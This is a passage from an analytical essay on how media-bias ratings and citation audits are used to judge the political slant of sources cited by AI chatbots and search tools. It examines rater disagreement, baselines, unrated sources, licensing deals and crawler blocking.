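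Raters can also agree because they make the same mistakes. AllSides sometimes considers outside research, and anyone who reads an outlet under its own name already knows what other people think of it. Suppose each rating is the sum of the outlet's real position, an error that both raters share and an error of the rater's own. If these parts are independent of one another, the correlation between the raters is

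(*P* + *S*) / (*P* + *S* + *E*)

where *P*, *S* and *E* are the variances of the three parts. With *P* = 8, *S* = 0 and *E* = 2, the correlation is 0.8. With *P* = 4, *S* = 4 and *E* = 2, it is also 0.8. But each rater's correlation with the real position is 0.89 in the first case and only 0.63 in the second. Nothing in the agreement between the two raters would reveal which case applies. The argument that MBFC matches other raters only because they all share an ideology is a claim that *S* is large, and a correlation can neither support nor refute it.

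The most serious problem for slant scores is that a correlation does not detect a shifted zero point. Suppose a chatbot cites five outlets and rater A scores them −2, −1, −1, 0 and +1. The average is −0.6, so the chatbot leans left by rater A's scores. Rater B sees the same differences between the outlets but puts the centre one point further left, which adds 1 to every score: −1, 0, 0, +1 and +2. The average is now +0.4, so the chatbot leans right by rater B's scores, even though the correlation between the two raters is exactly 1.

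This happens because the formula uses only each score's distance from its own rater's average:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*b* − *b̄*) / √[Σ(*a* − *ā*)² × Σ(*b* − *b̄*)²]

Adding 1 to every *b* also adds 1 to the average *b̄*, so the shift cancels out. Other statistics do change, such as the concordance correlation coefficient, which has the squared difference between the two averages in its denominator. For these five outlets it is 0.68. We can tell from this value that the raters disagree, but not whose centre is better.

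Real ratings can also correlate strongly but differ in their averages. The seven outlets that both the research assistants and MBFC scored average −0.28 on the assistants' scale and +2.06 on MBFC's, although the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.92. A chatbot that cited each outlet once would be rated slightly left on the assistants' scale and clearly right on MBFC's, a difference the correlation alone would not reveal. The scores may differ because the assistants read only climate articles, while MBFC rates everything an outlet publishes.

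Averaging ratings from several agencies reduces the effect of any one agency's quirks, but it does not correct a shift that all of them share. *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation* (2024) combined ratings from AllSides, Ad Fontes and MBFC into one number for each source, then used only the sign of that number. It counted a Democrat as politically aligned with a source if the number was below zero, and a Republican if it was above. For an outlet near the centre, a small shift in the zero point would reverse who counts as aligned.

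### From scores to labels and back

Many researchers use labels such as "Lean Left" instead of scores, then assign their own numbers to the labels. Each step can change a verdict even when the rater stays the same.

Suppose a chatbot cites four outlets that MBFC scores at −1.9, −1.9, −1.9 and +2.0. The average is −0.93, which is left of zero. On MBFC's scale, the first three outlets are Least Biased and the fourth is Right-Center. DomainDemo converted those labels to 0 and +0.33 for its comparison. With that conversion, the average is +0.08, which is right of zero.

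There is no standard way to convert MBFC's ratings into numbers. Yang and colleagues turned them into seven equally spaced steps. The University of North Carolina's *Methods and Data* describes a 67-step scale, from −33 to +33, which its makers read off the pictures on MBFC's website. Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues point out that the data feed offers only five steps between left and right. Three research teams could all report using MBFC and still have different numbers for the same outlet.

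Cut-offs give different labels to outlets that are nearly identical. In Ad Fontes scores that appear in Mediaite's *Major Digital News Outlets Ranked*, NBC News scores −6.14 and is labelled "Skews Left", while ABC News scores −3.92 and is labelled "Middle". Analysts scoring the same article typically differ by more than the 2.22 points between the two networks. *Analyzing Political Bias and Unfairness in News Articles* (2020) used a different boundary, treating every outlet that Ad Fontes labelled "skew left" or "skew right" as neutral. Under that rule, NBC and CNN (−6.92) would both be neutral.

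The choice of ratings can have a large effect on a result about AI. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, classified the news outlets that AI search tools cite by their DomainDemo scores, counting scores between −0.33 and +0.33 as centre. That range includes CNN, The New York Times, The Guardian and the Associated Press. AllSides now labels the last two Left. The Associated Press made up 12.2% of the news citations from OpenAI's models, and left-leaning sources made up 14.5%. If Yang had used the AllSides label for the Associated Press, the left-leaning share would have been almost 27%. Yang's cut-offs are also symmetrical around zero, although the DomainDemo paper, which has the same first author, warns that zero on its scale is not necessarily neutral. It suggests that users who need a dividing line calibrate the scores against the least biased websites in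 their own field.

Quality ratings have the same problem. NewsGuard treats scores below 60 out of 100 as a failure to meet basic standards. Lin and colleagues put all their ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 and found that 80% of the websites the fact-checkers rated fell below 0.60, compared with only 29% of those Ad Fontes rated. Much of that difference arises because the fact-checkers rated mostly poor websites and Ad Fontes mostly good ones. But the raters also disagree about whether individual outlets pass. Fox News gets 0.61 from Ad Fontes, 0.58 from MBFC, 0.57 from NewsGuard and 0.48 from the fact-checkers, so it passes only with Ad Fontes, although the first three scores are almost the same.

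Using ratings from different dates can also produce an apparent trend. *Shifting Polarization and Twitter News Influencers between two U.S. Presidential Elections* (2021) sorted news links from 2016 and 2020 using each year's ratings. AllSides moved CNN from Center to Lean Left between the two elections, so links to CNN changed category. Unless CNN's coverage changed, part of any growth in left-leaning content between the two years would be an artefact of the relabelling.

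### Rerunning a result with another rater

A direct way to test whether the choice of bias ratings matters is to repeat the analysis with a different set. Peterson did this for six language models that were current in June 2024 but are now outdated. Peterson gave each model 16 statements about each outlet, half supportive ("I'm dedicating myself to promoting" the outlet) and half hostile. GPT-3.5-turbo, one of the six, then graded each reply as praise (+1), neutral (0) or criticism (−1).

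Models might favour left-leaning outlets because of the outlets' politics or because those outlets are more reliable. To separate the two, Peterson used a regression to estimate the effect of an outlet's left-right score while holding its Ad Fontes reliability score constant. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 32B were significantly less favourable towards outlets further to the right when the left-right scores came from Ad Fontes. With AllSides scores, this was true only of Llama and Qwen.

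| Model | Effect of lean on praise, Ad Fontes | Effect of lean on praise, AllSides | Effect of reliability on praise, Ad Fontes | Effect of reliability on praise, AllSides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | −2.1 | −2.0 | +5.7 | +5.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | −2.2 | −2.7 | +2.6 | +1.3 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | −4.1 | −3.9 | +4.8 | +5.0 |

The table shows how many percentage points the chance of praise changes for an outlet one standard deviation further right or one standard deviation more reliable. The column headings name the source of the left-right scores.

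Gemini's effect is almost the same size with the AllSides ratings, but it is no longer statistically significant because the estimate is less precise. AllSides had no rating for some of the outlets, which reduced the number of replies per model from 1,560 to 1,200. Gemini's effect is still significant in a simpler linear regression that Peterson also ran on the AllSides data. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that Gemini is biased according to one rater and neutral according to the other.

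The change for Llama is larger. With Ad Fontes ratings, an outlet's reliability mattered slightly more than its politics. With AllSides ratings, politics mattered about twice as much as reliability, and the effect of reliability was no longer significant. The choice of ratings therefore changes whether Llama appears to respond more to an outlet's politics or to its reliability.

The outlets in the rerun changed along with the rater, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from each. Running both versions on only the outlets that both agencies rate would solve this. The rerun also does not test the reliability scores. Peterson replaced only the left-right scores and took the reliability scores from Ad Fontes both times because no public alternative appeared to exist.

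A much larger comparison of ratings concerns an older kind of AI, the algorithm that ranked posts on Twitter. When Twitter began to personalise its home feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a feed in reverse chronological order. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared those users with a sample of users whose feeds the algorithm ranked. It measured amplification, where a value of 50% means that users with ranked feeds were 50% more likely to encounter a set of posts than users with chronological feeds. The study then grouped posts linking to news articles by the outlet's rating, once with AllSides (about 101 million posts) and once with Ad Fontes (about 89 million).

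With AllSides ratings, the algorithm amplified partisan outlets on both sides more than centrist ones, and the right only marginally more than the left. With Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left had notably low amplification, at 10.5%. The neutral group's amplification was also significantly lower than that of the remaining groups, which differed little from each other. The right was amplified at least as much as the left under both sets of ratings, but the size of the gap changed, and only the AllSides ratings showed the algorithm favouring both extremes about equally.

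Huszár and colleagues traced the difference in their results to how the two agencies rated outlets on the left. AllSides and Ad Fontes largely agreed about outlets on the right, but Ad Fontes tended to place those on the left closer to neutral. An outlet that counts as Left in one analysis may be near the middle in the other, which changes the average of both groups. The researchers declined to say which agency was better and published both results.

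Researchers who study quality also sometimes use more than one set of ratings. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* classified websites with both NewsGuard and MBFC so that its results would not depend on one organisation's definition of "unreliable".

### The dispute over NewsGuard's scores

One rater's left-right labels can also be used as evidence that another rater is biased. The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative media watchdog, sorted outlets by their AllSides labels and averaged each group's NewsGuard scores. In December 2023, it found averages of 91 out of 100 for the left and 65 for the right. *OpenAI Chatbot CAUGHT Touting Legacy Media* (2024), on the MRC's own news site NewsBusters, presents this gap as proof that NewsGuard is biased. Two other rounds gave similar averages, 93 and 66 in NewsBusters' *NewsGuard Leaves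 USA Today’s Perfect Score Unchanged* and 91 and 66 in the Washington Examiner's *Media ‘watchdog’ grades with heavy left-wing bias*. The MRC makes the same charge against Ad Fontes, citing averages of 64% for the left and 32% for the right.

The dispute extends to AI because chatbots recommend news sources. When MRC researchers asked a version of GPT-4 for the five worst news outlets in America, it declined to name any and referred the researchers to Ad Fontes and NewsGuard. The MRC counted this as left-wing bias in the chatbot. Whether that judgment is fair depends largely on whether the two raters are biased.

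The repeated rounds make the gap look reliable. But inferring from it that the rater is biased requires assuming that outlets on the left and right of AllSides' list are equally good. The averages can't show that, and neither can AllSides' ratings, which don't measure accuracy. The 26-point gap could come from a biased rater, a real difference in quality, or some of each.

An even-handed rater could produce these averages. Suppose NewsGuard gave every long-established newspaper or broadcaster 95 and every small partisan website 55, whatever its politics. If established organisations made up 90% of the left-leaning outlets on the list and 25% of the right-leaning ones, the averages would be 91 and 65. These proportions are invented, but the Complexity Science Hub (2025), a research institute in Vienna, gives a similar explanation for the low scores of conservative sources. After studying NewsGuard's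 database, it judged an inherent bias against those sources unlikely and attributed their scores to the large number of right-wing websites in the United States that do not follow professional standards.

According to ScienceBlog, the study covered nine countries, and the low scores were concentrated in the United States, particularly among right-leaning outlets. This is some evidence against a general dislike of conservatives among NewsGuard's staff, which ought to show up in Germany or France as well. It doesn't rule out a problem with the American ratings, and an analysis of NewsGuard's scores can't establish whether its staff would have marked down a left-leaning site for the same fault.

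Other raters offer some support for NewsGuard. On the common scale that Lin and colleagues used, NewsGuard puts The New York Times 0.43 points above Fox News. The gap is 0.52 for the fact-checkers, 0.38 for a list by academic researchers, 0.25 for MBFC and 0.20 for Ad Fontes. All five rate the Times higher, and NewsGuard's gap is the second largest. This comparison covers only two outlets, partly because NewsGuard allowed the researchers to publish just five of its scores. It also won't persuade anyone who thinks the other raters are biased too, as the MRC thinks Ad Fontes is.

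Critics also offer evidence that NewsGuard itself is biased. The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, found that 20 of NewsGuard's executives and advisers donated to Democratic candidates between 2015 and 2022, and six to Republicans. The donations are a reason to check the scores, but they are not evidence that any particular score is wrong. The MRC's complaint about USA Today is more relevant because it concerns a specific score. The newspaper kept its perfect 100 after an audit found that some people it had quoted appeared to be fabricated. This leniency would be political bias only if NewsGuard denied it to a conservative paper that handled a comparable scandal in a comparable way, which one example can't show.

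Opinion polls can't settle the matter. The Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed Americans about 30 major news sources and found that Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to trust many of them, including the main television networks. A panel of Democrats would probably find NewsGuard's scores about right, and a panel of Republicans would find them unfair. A balanced panel would produce a compromise between the parties' levels of trust, which doesn't measure how often an outlet gets things wrong.

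Better evidence would come from checking the individual judgements behind the scores. NewsGuard's nine criteria include whether a site publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. According to NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings*, its detailed reports give specific examples of content that made a publisher fail a criterion, and analysts ask publishers for comment first. Researchers could collect these examples, remove outlets' names and political clues, and add similar material from outlets that passed. Reviewers from the left and right would then apply the same criteria. If left-leaning outlets had passed despite faults that made right-leaning ones fail, that would be direct evidence of a double standard.

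Hiding outlets' names from raters is important. *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* (2020) found signs that people rating climate articles had used the source's political leaning as a proxy for its credibility. Hiding names is also practical, at least for some judgements. In a blind survey by AllSides in December 2025, 420 people rated content from the television channel MS NOW, and Democrats, independents and Republicans all placed it on the left. That survey asked about bias, but the same design would work for rating sourcing or corrections.

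A second test would need a measure of quality that owes nothing to NewsGuard. Politically mixed teams could check a random sample of each outlet's articles for factual errors and uncorrected mistakes. A researcher could then fit the equation

NewsGuard score = *a* + *b* × quality + *c* × lean

where quality is the independent measure and lean runs from left to right. If the gap came entirely from quality, *c* would be close to zero. A clearly negative *c* would mean that right-leaning outlets get lower scores than left-leaning ones of the same measured quality. This still requires care, because a rough measure of quality would remove only part of the real difference and leave the rest in *c*, where it would look like bias. The criteria could be at fault as well. Suppose NewsGuard applied a rule about separating news from opinion evenly, but more conservative outlets happened to mix the two.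 Whether the rule belongs in a measure of reliability would then be a question about values.

Peterson's finding that reliability explains more than politics for most chatbots depends on the same unresolved assumption, that Ad Fontes' reliability scores are fair to both sides. If they are, chatbots that favour highly rated outlets are responding to quality. If the scores are too low for conservative outlets, holding them constant removes part of the political slant the study was trying to detect.

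## What do outlet ratings reveal about the sources AI cites?

A citation audit is a study that collects the sources an AI system cites and scores them by outlet. It applies the method from the estate-tax example, where links to outlets rated −1, −1 and 0 gave a reply a score of −0.67, to thousands of links. Two of the largest audits measure from different baselines, so their findings can both be right even though they seem to conflict. One found a liberal tilt in the news that AI search tools cite. The other found that Google's AI summaries cite fewer left-leaning sources than its ordinary search results do.

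### How a citation audit works

In an audit, the researcher writes a set of questions or takes them from real users, then collects AI answers to them. Answers without links give the researcher no outlets to rate, and some systems produce many such answers. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries and found that 38% of Gemini's responses and 82% of Grok's cited no website.

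The researcher then reduces each link to its domain, such as nytimes.com. This can credit an article to the wrong outlet. If a chatbot links to a Reuters story on Yahoo, for example, the audit counts it as Yahoo. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* found that the tools cited syndicated and copied versions of articles and made up some links.

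Next, the researcher looks up each domain in a list of ratings. The audit's coverage is the share of cited sources that have a rating, and the analysis usually excludes unrated sources.

The measured slant also depends on whether researchers pool all citations or calculate shares for each answer and then average them. Pooling gives more weight to answers with many links. Suppose one answer cites ten centrist outlets and another cites a single left-leaning one. Left-leaning outlets make up 9% of the 11 pooled citations, but their average share per answer is 50%.

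The last step is to compare the result with a baseline, such as the sources an ordinary search engine returns for the same questions. A researcher who skips this step is implicitly using the rating list's zero point as the baseline.

### Yang's audit: a tilt measured from zero

Yang used conversations from AI Search Arena, a platform where people ask two AI search systems the same question and choose the better answer. The data cover 24,069 conversations from March to May 2025 and 12 now-outdated models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained 366,087 links to 83,533 domains. Yang identified 1,795 of these domains as news outlets, which received 9.0% of the links.

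DomainDemo, which scores outlets by who shared them on Twitter, covered 98.6% of the news citations. The table uses Yang's cut-offs of −0.33 and +0.33.

| Provider | Left-leaning | Centre | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% |

(The paper gives the centre shares of Google and Perplexity the other way round, but only this order makes the rows add up to about 100%.)

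Google's models cited about 33 left-leaning sources for every right-leaning one, and Perplexity's cited about 20. Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias. He also points out that left-leaning and centre sources together make up over 98% of news citations. This is weaker evidence of liberal bias, because the figure would be 100% for a system that cited only centrist outlets.

Part of the "liberal" tilt in AI citations comes from foreign outlets that an American scale doesn't fit. Among the 20 news sites that OpenAI's models cited most, those Yang classed as left-leaning account for 6.1% of news citations, and El País, Le Monde and the Russian business site RBC supply 3.9 points of that. For Google, Al Jazeera, The Hindu and the Chinese portal Sina supply 4.6 of 5.6 points, and for Perplexity, Sina and RBC supply 2.8 of 3.6. Sina's score reflects the few Americans who tweeted links to it,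 not where Sina stands in Chinese politics. The top 20 cover less than half of each provider's left-leaning citations, so the foreign share of the whole could be quite different.

Yang also examined whether users' questions could explain the tilt. He ran a regression on 9,098 answers to English-language questions, controlling for topic, purpose, length and the user's country. In the regression's reference case, the predicted share of news citations was 18.5% for left-leaning outlets and 2.5% for right-leaning ones. The left-leaning share was about 10 points higher for users in Mexico and Russia than for those in the United States. Differences between the providers were small by comparison, and Yang concludes that the pattern comes mainly from the AI systems rather than the questions.

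That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The regression explains only 12% of the variation in the left-leaning share. Yang did not put the same questions to an ordinary search engine, so he can't rule out that the AI systems were passing on a tilt already present in search results. He acknowledges elsewhere in the paper that an observational study can't identify the cause. Most of the questions were about subjects such as technology or entertainment, so the audit shows little about what these systems cite when someone asks about abortion or immigration.

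In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the sources was significantly associated with which answer users preferred.

### Aral, Li and Zuo's audit: a difference from search

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) compared Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results, to the ordinary results for the same searches. They report 24,000 queries in 243 countries. This total counts about 12,000 queries (11,372 according to the supplement) twice, because they ran them in seven of the countries in 2024 and in all 243 in 2025. The searches produced 2.8 million results.

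Aral and colleagues measured sources' political lean with Media Bias/Fact Check (MBFC), which Ruiz Iglesias and colleagues want researchers to abandon. They merged its labels into left, centre and right, then calculated each group's share of the sources in AI Overviews and in ordinary results, for each combination of country and query that returned both. The AI Overviews had a significantly smaller share of left-leaning sources and significantly larger shares of centrist and right-leaning ones.

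"Significantly" here means that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. With so many results, even a tiny gap could be statistically significant. The paper shows gap sizes only in a chart.

The queries were mostly nonpolitical. Most came from public collections of real searches, and they included coding questions and Amazon product searches. The largest of the seven topics was "Internet, Technology, Media", with 3,421 queries, and none was politics. All the queries were in English, even those run from Japan or Brazil. Each combination of country and query counts once, so the United States has little more weight than Rwanda. The result therefore describes English-language searches around the world rather than what American voters see.

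The "centre" share is also hard to interpret, because Aral and colleagues include sites that MBFC labels "Pro-Science" in it. If AI Overviews cite more scientific sites than ordinary search does, the centre share rises and the left share can fall even if the political sources stay the same. Other AI products do send a larger share of their visitors to such sites. *LLMs as Gatekeepers* (Zhou, Proserpio and Goli, 2026) estimated how many visitors five AI platforms sent to 8,082 news and media sites in 2025. Academic journals received 10–16% of those visits, but only 1.7% of visits from ordinary search.

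### Why the two findings are compatible

Suppose, for illustration, that the sources in ordinary search results are 45% left-leaning, 35% centrist and 20% right-leaning, and those cited in AI summaries are 38% left-leaning, 40% centrist and 22% right-leaning. The summaries lean left because they cite more left-leaning than right-leaning sources. They are still to the right of ordinary search because they cite a smaller share of left-leaning sources and a larger share of right-leaning ones. Yang compares left-leaning with right-leaning citations, while Aral and colleagues compare AI summaries with ordinary search.

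Earlier research makes this combination plausible. Yang describes several studies in which Google's results and top stories leaned left. He also describes an audit in which Jaidka and Furniturewala sent more than 80,000 queries to Google News and to a search tool based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The AI tool's sources leaned left, but slightly less than those of Google News.

The two large audits used different questions, ratings and systems, so their results don't confirm each other. Both covered Google products, but Yang studied Gemini models with web search, while Aral and colleagues studied AI Overviews. Zhang and colleagues found that the domains cited by Google's ordinary search, its AI Mode and Gemini differed by at least 30%.

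Zhou and colleagues' data show how much a platform's apparent slant depends on the baseline, even when the ratings stay the same. They averaged MBFC's scores for the sites that each platform sent visitors to, weighted by the number of visits. Visits also depend on which links people clicked, so these averages don't measure citations alone. The table compares three of the platforms with three baselines. The third baseline, the average of all the sites that MBFC rates, is right of centre.

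| Baseline | Perplexity (−0.41) | ChatGPT (−0.48) | Claude (−0.72) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBFC's zero | −0.41 | −0.48 | −0.72 |
| Visits from ordinary search (−0.43) | +0.02 | −0.05 | −0.29 |
| Average site on MBFC's list (+1.0) | −1.41 | −1.48 | −1.72 |

The sources Perplexity cites are rated slightly left of zero, level with those from ordinary search and far to the left of a random draw from MBFC's list. Claude's sources are to the left of all three baselines, and Zhou and colleagues call Claude the most left-leaning of the five platforms. But Claude's score of −0.72 is well inside the range MBFC labels "Least Biased", which extends to −1.9.

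Averages can also hide differences, because left- and right-leaning sites cancel out. ChatGPT and ordinary search have almost the same average, but centrist sites receive 53–66% of visits from the AI platforms and 31.2% of those from ordinary search. The AI platforms send a much smaller share of visits to both left- and right-leaning sites.

None of these baselines is neutral. Comparing an AI system with Google is useful for showing what changes when people switch from one to the other, but a system that matches Google's results will share any slant they have. A baseline of equal numbers of left and right sources would require a system to cite both sides equally even on subjects where one side has published little.

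### The sources without ratings

MBFC had ratings for only 18.7% of the references in the AI Overviews and 20.8% of the ordinary results. If *c* is the coverage and *p* is the left-leaning share of the rated sources, then the left-leaning share of all sources must lie between

*c* × *p* and *c* × *p* + (1 − *c*)

Suppose 40% of the rated references in AI Overviews were left-leaning (an invented figure). The true share could then be anywhere from 7.5%, if no unrated source leans left, to 88.8%, if all of them do. If the figure for ordinary results were 45%, the range would be 9.4% to 88.6%. The ranges overlap almost completely, so the ratings alone can't establish which list has a larger share of left-leaning sources.

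These limits are too wide for claims about news, because most of the unrated sites are not news sites. A search for a shoe size or a line of computer code may return results with no politics to rate. For claims about news, the relevant coverage is the share of cited news outlets that have a rating, which is 98.6% in Yang's audit. The left-leaning share is 14.5% among rated outlets, so it must be between 14.3% and 15.7% among all cited news outlets. However, Yang scored only about 8.9% of all links, a smaller share than Aral and colleagues did. The result is solid for news but doesn't apply to the other 91% of citations.

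Those other citations can still be slanted. An answer about gun laws, for example, might link to a campaign group, a think tank or a government agency. In Yang's data, 10% of all citations led to social media, where users write the posts, so a single label for the whole site is nearly meaningless. MBFC rates some organisations and journals, but nobody knows how representative those are of the rest.

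The ratings are probably not missing at random, which makes the gaps more serious. Raters tend to start with well-known outlets, so new, small and foreign sites are more likely to be unrated. An AI system could therefore shift towards obscure partisan websites without any change in its score. This is a practical concern, because 37% of the domains in Zhang and colleagues' data appeared in AI search but never in the results from Google or Bing.

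### Counting contracts and crawler blocks

Political groups have applied outlet ratings to a stage before citation, the material that AI companies can obtain. The conservative Media Research Center (MRC) counted 97 licensing agreements between media companies and Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI, according to NewsBusters' *MRC Warns Trump Admin* (2025). Of the 39 media companies that AllSides had rated, the MRC reported that 59% leaned left and 5% leaned right. It asked the White House budget director whether the contracts violate the president's order on ideological neutrality in AI.

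The methodology note lists 21 outlets on the left, 14 in the centre and two on the right, which adds up to 37, not 39. The first number should probably be 23, which is 59% of 39 and makes the total correct. The article also gives 21 as the number of left-leaning outlets that have deals with OpenAI alone, which may be the source of the mistake. The Associated Press is counted twice because it has contracts with both OpenAI and Google. Counting it once would give 22 of 38, or 58%, so neither problem changes the left-leaning share much.

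Coverage is a bigger problem, because 58 of the 97 agreements are unrated and the left-leaning share could be anything from 24% to 84%. Some of the unrated partners aren't news outlets at all, such as the book publisher HarperCollins. The count also gives a deal with a magazine the same weight as one with a global news agency, and it has no baseline. If most publishers with large archives to sell are left-leaning by AllSides' ratings, a company that bought from everyone would end up with a similar list.

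MRC Free Speech America similarly claims that in one December, Google News promoted left-leaning sources 70.3% of the time and right-leaning sources 1.3% of the time. MRC doesn't say what share of that month's news came from each side.

Dewey Square Group, a Washington public affairs firm, raised the opposite concern. It grouped 153 American news and political outlets by their MBFC ratings and checked how they treated 27 AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies. A website can ask crawlers to stay away through a file called robots.txt. PSG Consulting and Innovating for the Public Good's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026) reports that crawlers could reach less than 40% of the material from centre-left outlets and almost 80% of that from far-right ones. Of the seven most important crawlers, the median centre-left outlet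 blocked all and the median conservative outlet blocked none.

Larger academic studies support the basic pattern. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 34.2% of news outlets disallow GPTBot, which OpenAI uses to collect training data. Zhou and colleagues instead studied crawlers that fetch pages for search and for answering users. Outlets that MBFC rates as Least Biased or Left-Center made up 52% of their sample but 75–92% of the outlets that blocked a given platform.

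But a model's training data can differ from what crawlers are allowed to collect. The Dewey Square study didn't examine any training data, though Pressing Issues' *Biased and Bogus Sources Are Powering AI* cites it as showing that models are "disproportionately trained" on right-leaning and unreliable content. A company may have copied articles before a site asked crawlers to stay away, or it may buy them under licence or ignore the request. Researchers for the Columbia Journalism Review found that several chatbots seemed to ignore such requests. Even according to the press release, later stages of training may partly offset the imbalance, and AI companies disclose too little for anyone to check.

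The two counts lean in opposite directions, but both may reflect the same behaviour. A publisher that blocks crawlers can sell access to its pages, so the outlets that block most could also be the ones that sign most contracts. If many of those outlets are large and left of centre, the contracts will lean left and the freely available pages will lean right, but neither count shows which way the AI's answers lean.

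### Where a skewed list can come from

A tilt in citations can arise at several points between the publication of the news and the finished answer. Let *P* be the average left-right score of everything published that is relevant to a question, *A* the average for the part that the system can access, *R* the average for the pages its search retrieves, and *C* the average for the pages it cites. Then

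*C* = *P* + (*A* − *P*) + (*R* − *A*) + (*C* − *R*)

The four terms are supply, access, retrieval and the model's own choice. Suppose *P* is −0.20, *A* is −0.10, *R* is −0.30 and *C* is −0.25 (invented figures). Supply moved the list 0.20 to the left, access moved it 0.10 to the right, the search tool moved it 0.20 to the left, and the model moved it 0.05 to the right. An audit of the citations alone would give only the final −0.25, and a reader might blame the model for that leftward slant.

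An AI system may cite an outlet often because that outlet has published the most on the question. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) tested AI models on political claims and found that the OpenAI models with web search cited the fact-checking site PolitiFact more than any other site. The DomainDemo scores of their sources peaked at −0.3, PolitiFact's score. A system with no political preference would produce much the same peak if PolitiFact had published the most relevant articles.

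Licensing deals may affect which outlets AI models cite. OpenAI has contracts with the Financial Times and The Atlantic, and in Yang's data the Financial Times received 7.0% of the news citations from OpenAI's models and The Atlantic 1.5%. Neither is among the 20 news sites that Google's or Perplexity's models cited most, although other differences between the companies could also explain this. The effect of blocking is clearer. Zhou and colleagues compared news sites before and after they blocked Perplexity's crawler with sites that had not blocked it, and found that blocking cut visits from Perplexity by 46–48%.

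When the share of similar sites blocking Perplexity rose by 10 percentage points, visits to the remaining sites rose by about 52% if "similar" meant the same size, but by only about 4% if it meant the same political lean. The visitors therefore did not simply move to other outlets with the same politics, so blocking by large centrist and left-leaning publishers can change the political mix of what people see.

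Access cannot fully explain the differences in slant, though. Few sites block Claude or Grok (484 and 271 by December 2025, compared with 2,613 for ChatGPT). If blocking were the main cause, Claude and Grok should have similar averages, but Claude's is −0.72 and Grok's is −0.47, which is almost the same as ChatGPT's.

Evidence from outside the United States also suggests that the sources an AI system cites can be a poor indicator of its political slant. *Revealed*, a report by the British think tank IPPR, finds that ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera and Marie Claire than on the BBC. A political preference is unlikely to explain favouring a right-wing television channel, a Qatari broadcaster and a fashion magazine, so access seems a likelier explanation. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested a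 Gemini-based service that answers Icelanders' questions about the European Union. In 287 answers based on web search, the service never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and Iceland's most widely used news source.

Auditors who write their own questions can influence the results without meaning to, because both the wording and the purpose of a question can matter. Someone who searches for "death tax" will probably find different articles from someone who searches for "estate tax". Yang reviews studies of Google that found that queries differ in political orientation and that the results differ with them. In Yang's regression, the left-leaning share was 6.5 points lower for requests for guidance than for requests for recommendations.

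Before the 2026 midterm elections, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported on sites of unknown origin that targeted important races for the House of Representatives. ChatGPT drew on these sites in its responses, while Google's products avoided promoting them. The same sites were online for both companies, so the difference must have arisen in access, retrieval or the model's choice of sources. This could happen without ChatGPT favouring Democrats, since it might just be worse at filtering out dubious websites.

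To study the model's choice of sources separately, researchers have to remove the search step. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) does this in one test by asking a model to rank two news sources by their journalistic standards. The model sees only an identifying detail for each, such as its web address, social media handle or founding year, so any preference must come from what the model already associates with those details. But a model that ranks one newspaper above another might still cite the second if its article answers the question better.

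Instructions seem to have a limited effect on what a system cites. When Einarsson and colleagues put a list of trusted domains in the prompt, the share of citations to those domains rose only from 12% to 21%. The model in their test wrote the search queries and picked the pages, so the result doesn't show whether its searches missed the trusted sites or the model found them but didn't pick them.

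### Partisan sites posing as local news

Source labels are more defensible when they record a fact about a website, such as who runs it, rather than a position on a left-right scale. In September 2026, NewsGuard analysts published an audit in Politico of how chatbots use partisan sites that look like local newspapers. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), they tested seven chatbots with election prompts involving 12 such sites, six on each side. Of the 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one of the sites, and only one identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

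The rates ranged from 70.8% for ChatGPT to 29.2% for Grok. These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot, so one answer changes a chatbot's rate by about four points. The gap between Gemini (41.7%) and Meta AI (37.5%) is one answer. The prompts involved these sites, so the audit doesn't show how often the sites appear in answers to ordinary questions about an election.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%, although the number of sites on each side was equal. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more often during the period, which could explain the gap without any preference for the left. If they had published three times as many relevant articles, a system that picked articles at random would show about the same ratio.

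The finding about disclosure doesn't have this problem, because it doesn't require a zero point or agreement on what counts as left or right. The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media, and The Alaska Navigator belongs to One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans. The Juneau Independent, a local news outlet with no connection to either, established this through ordinary reporting. Readers can check who owns a site, and anyone researching a Senate candidate would surely want to know that one side's supporters publish the source.

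NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. That is a reason for others to repeat the test, which is fairly easy because scoring an answer only requires checking whether it mentions a site's political ties.

A left-right audit would probably have missed these sites. The Alaska Independent registered its web address on May 30, 2026, more than four years after DomainDemo's data end. An audit that used DomainDemo's scores would have had to exclude the site, so relying on it would not have made a chatbot look more partisan.

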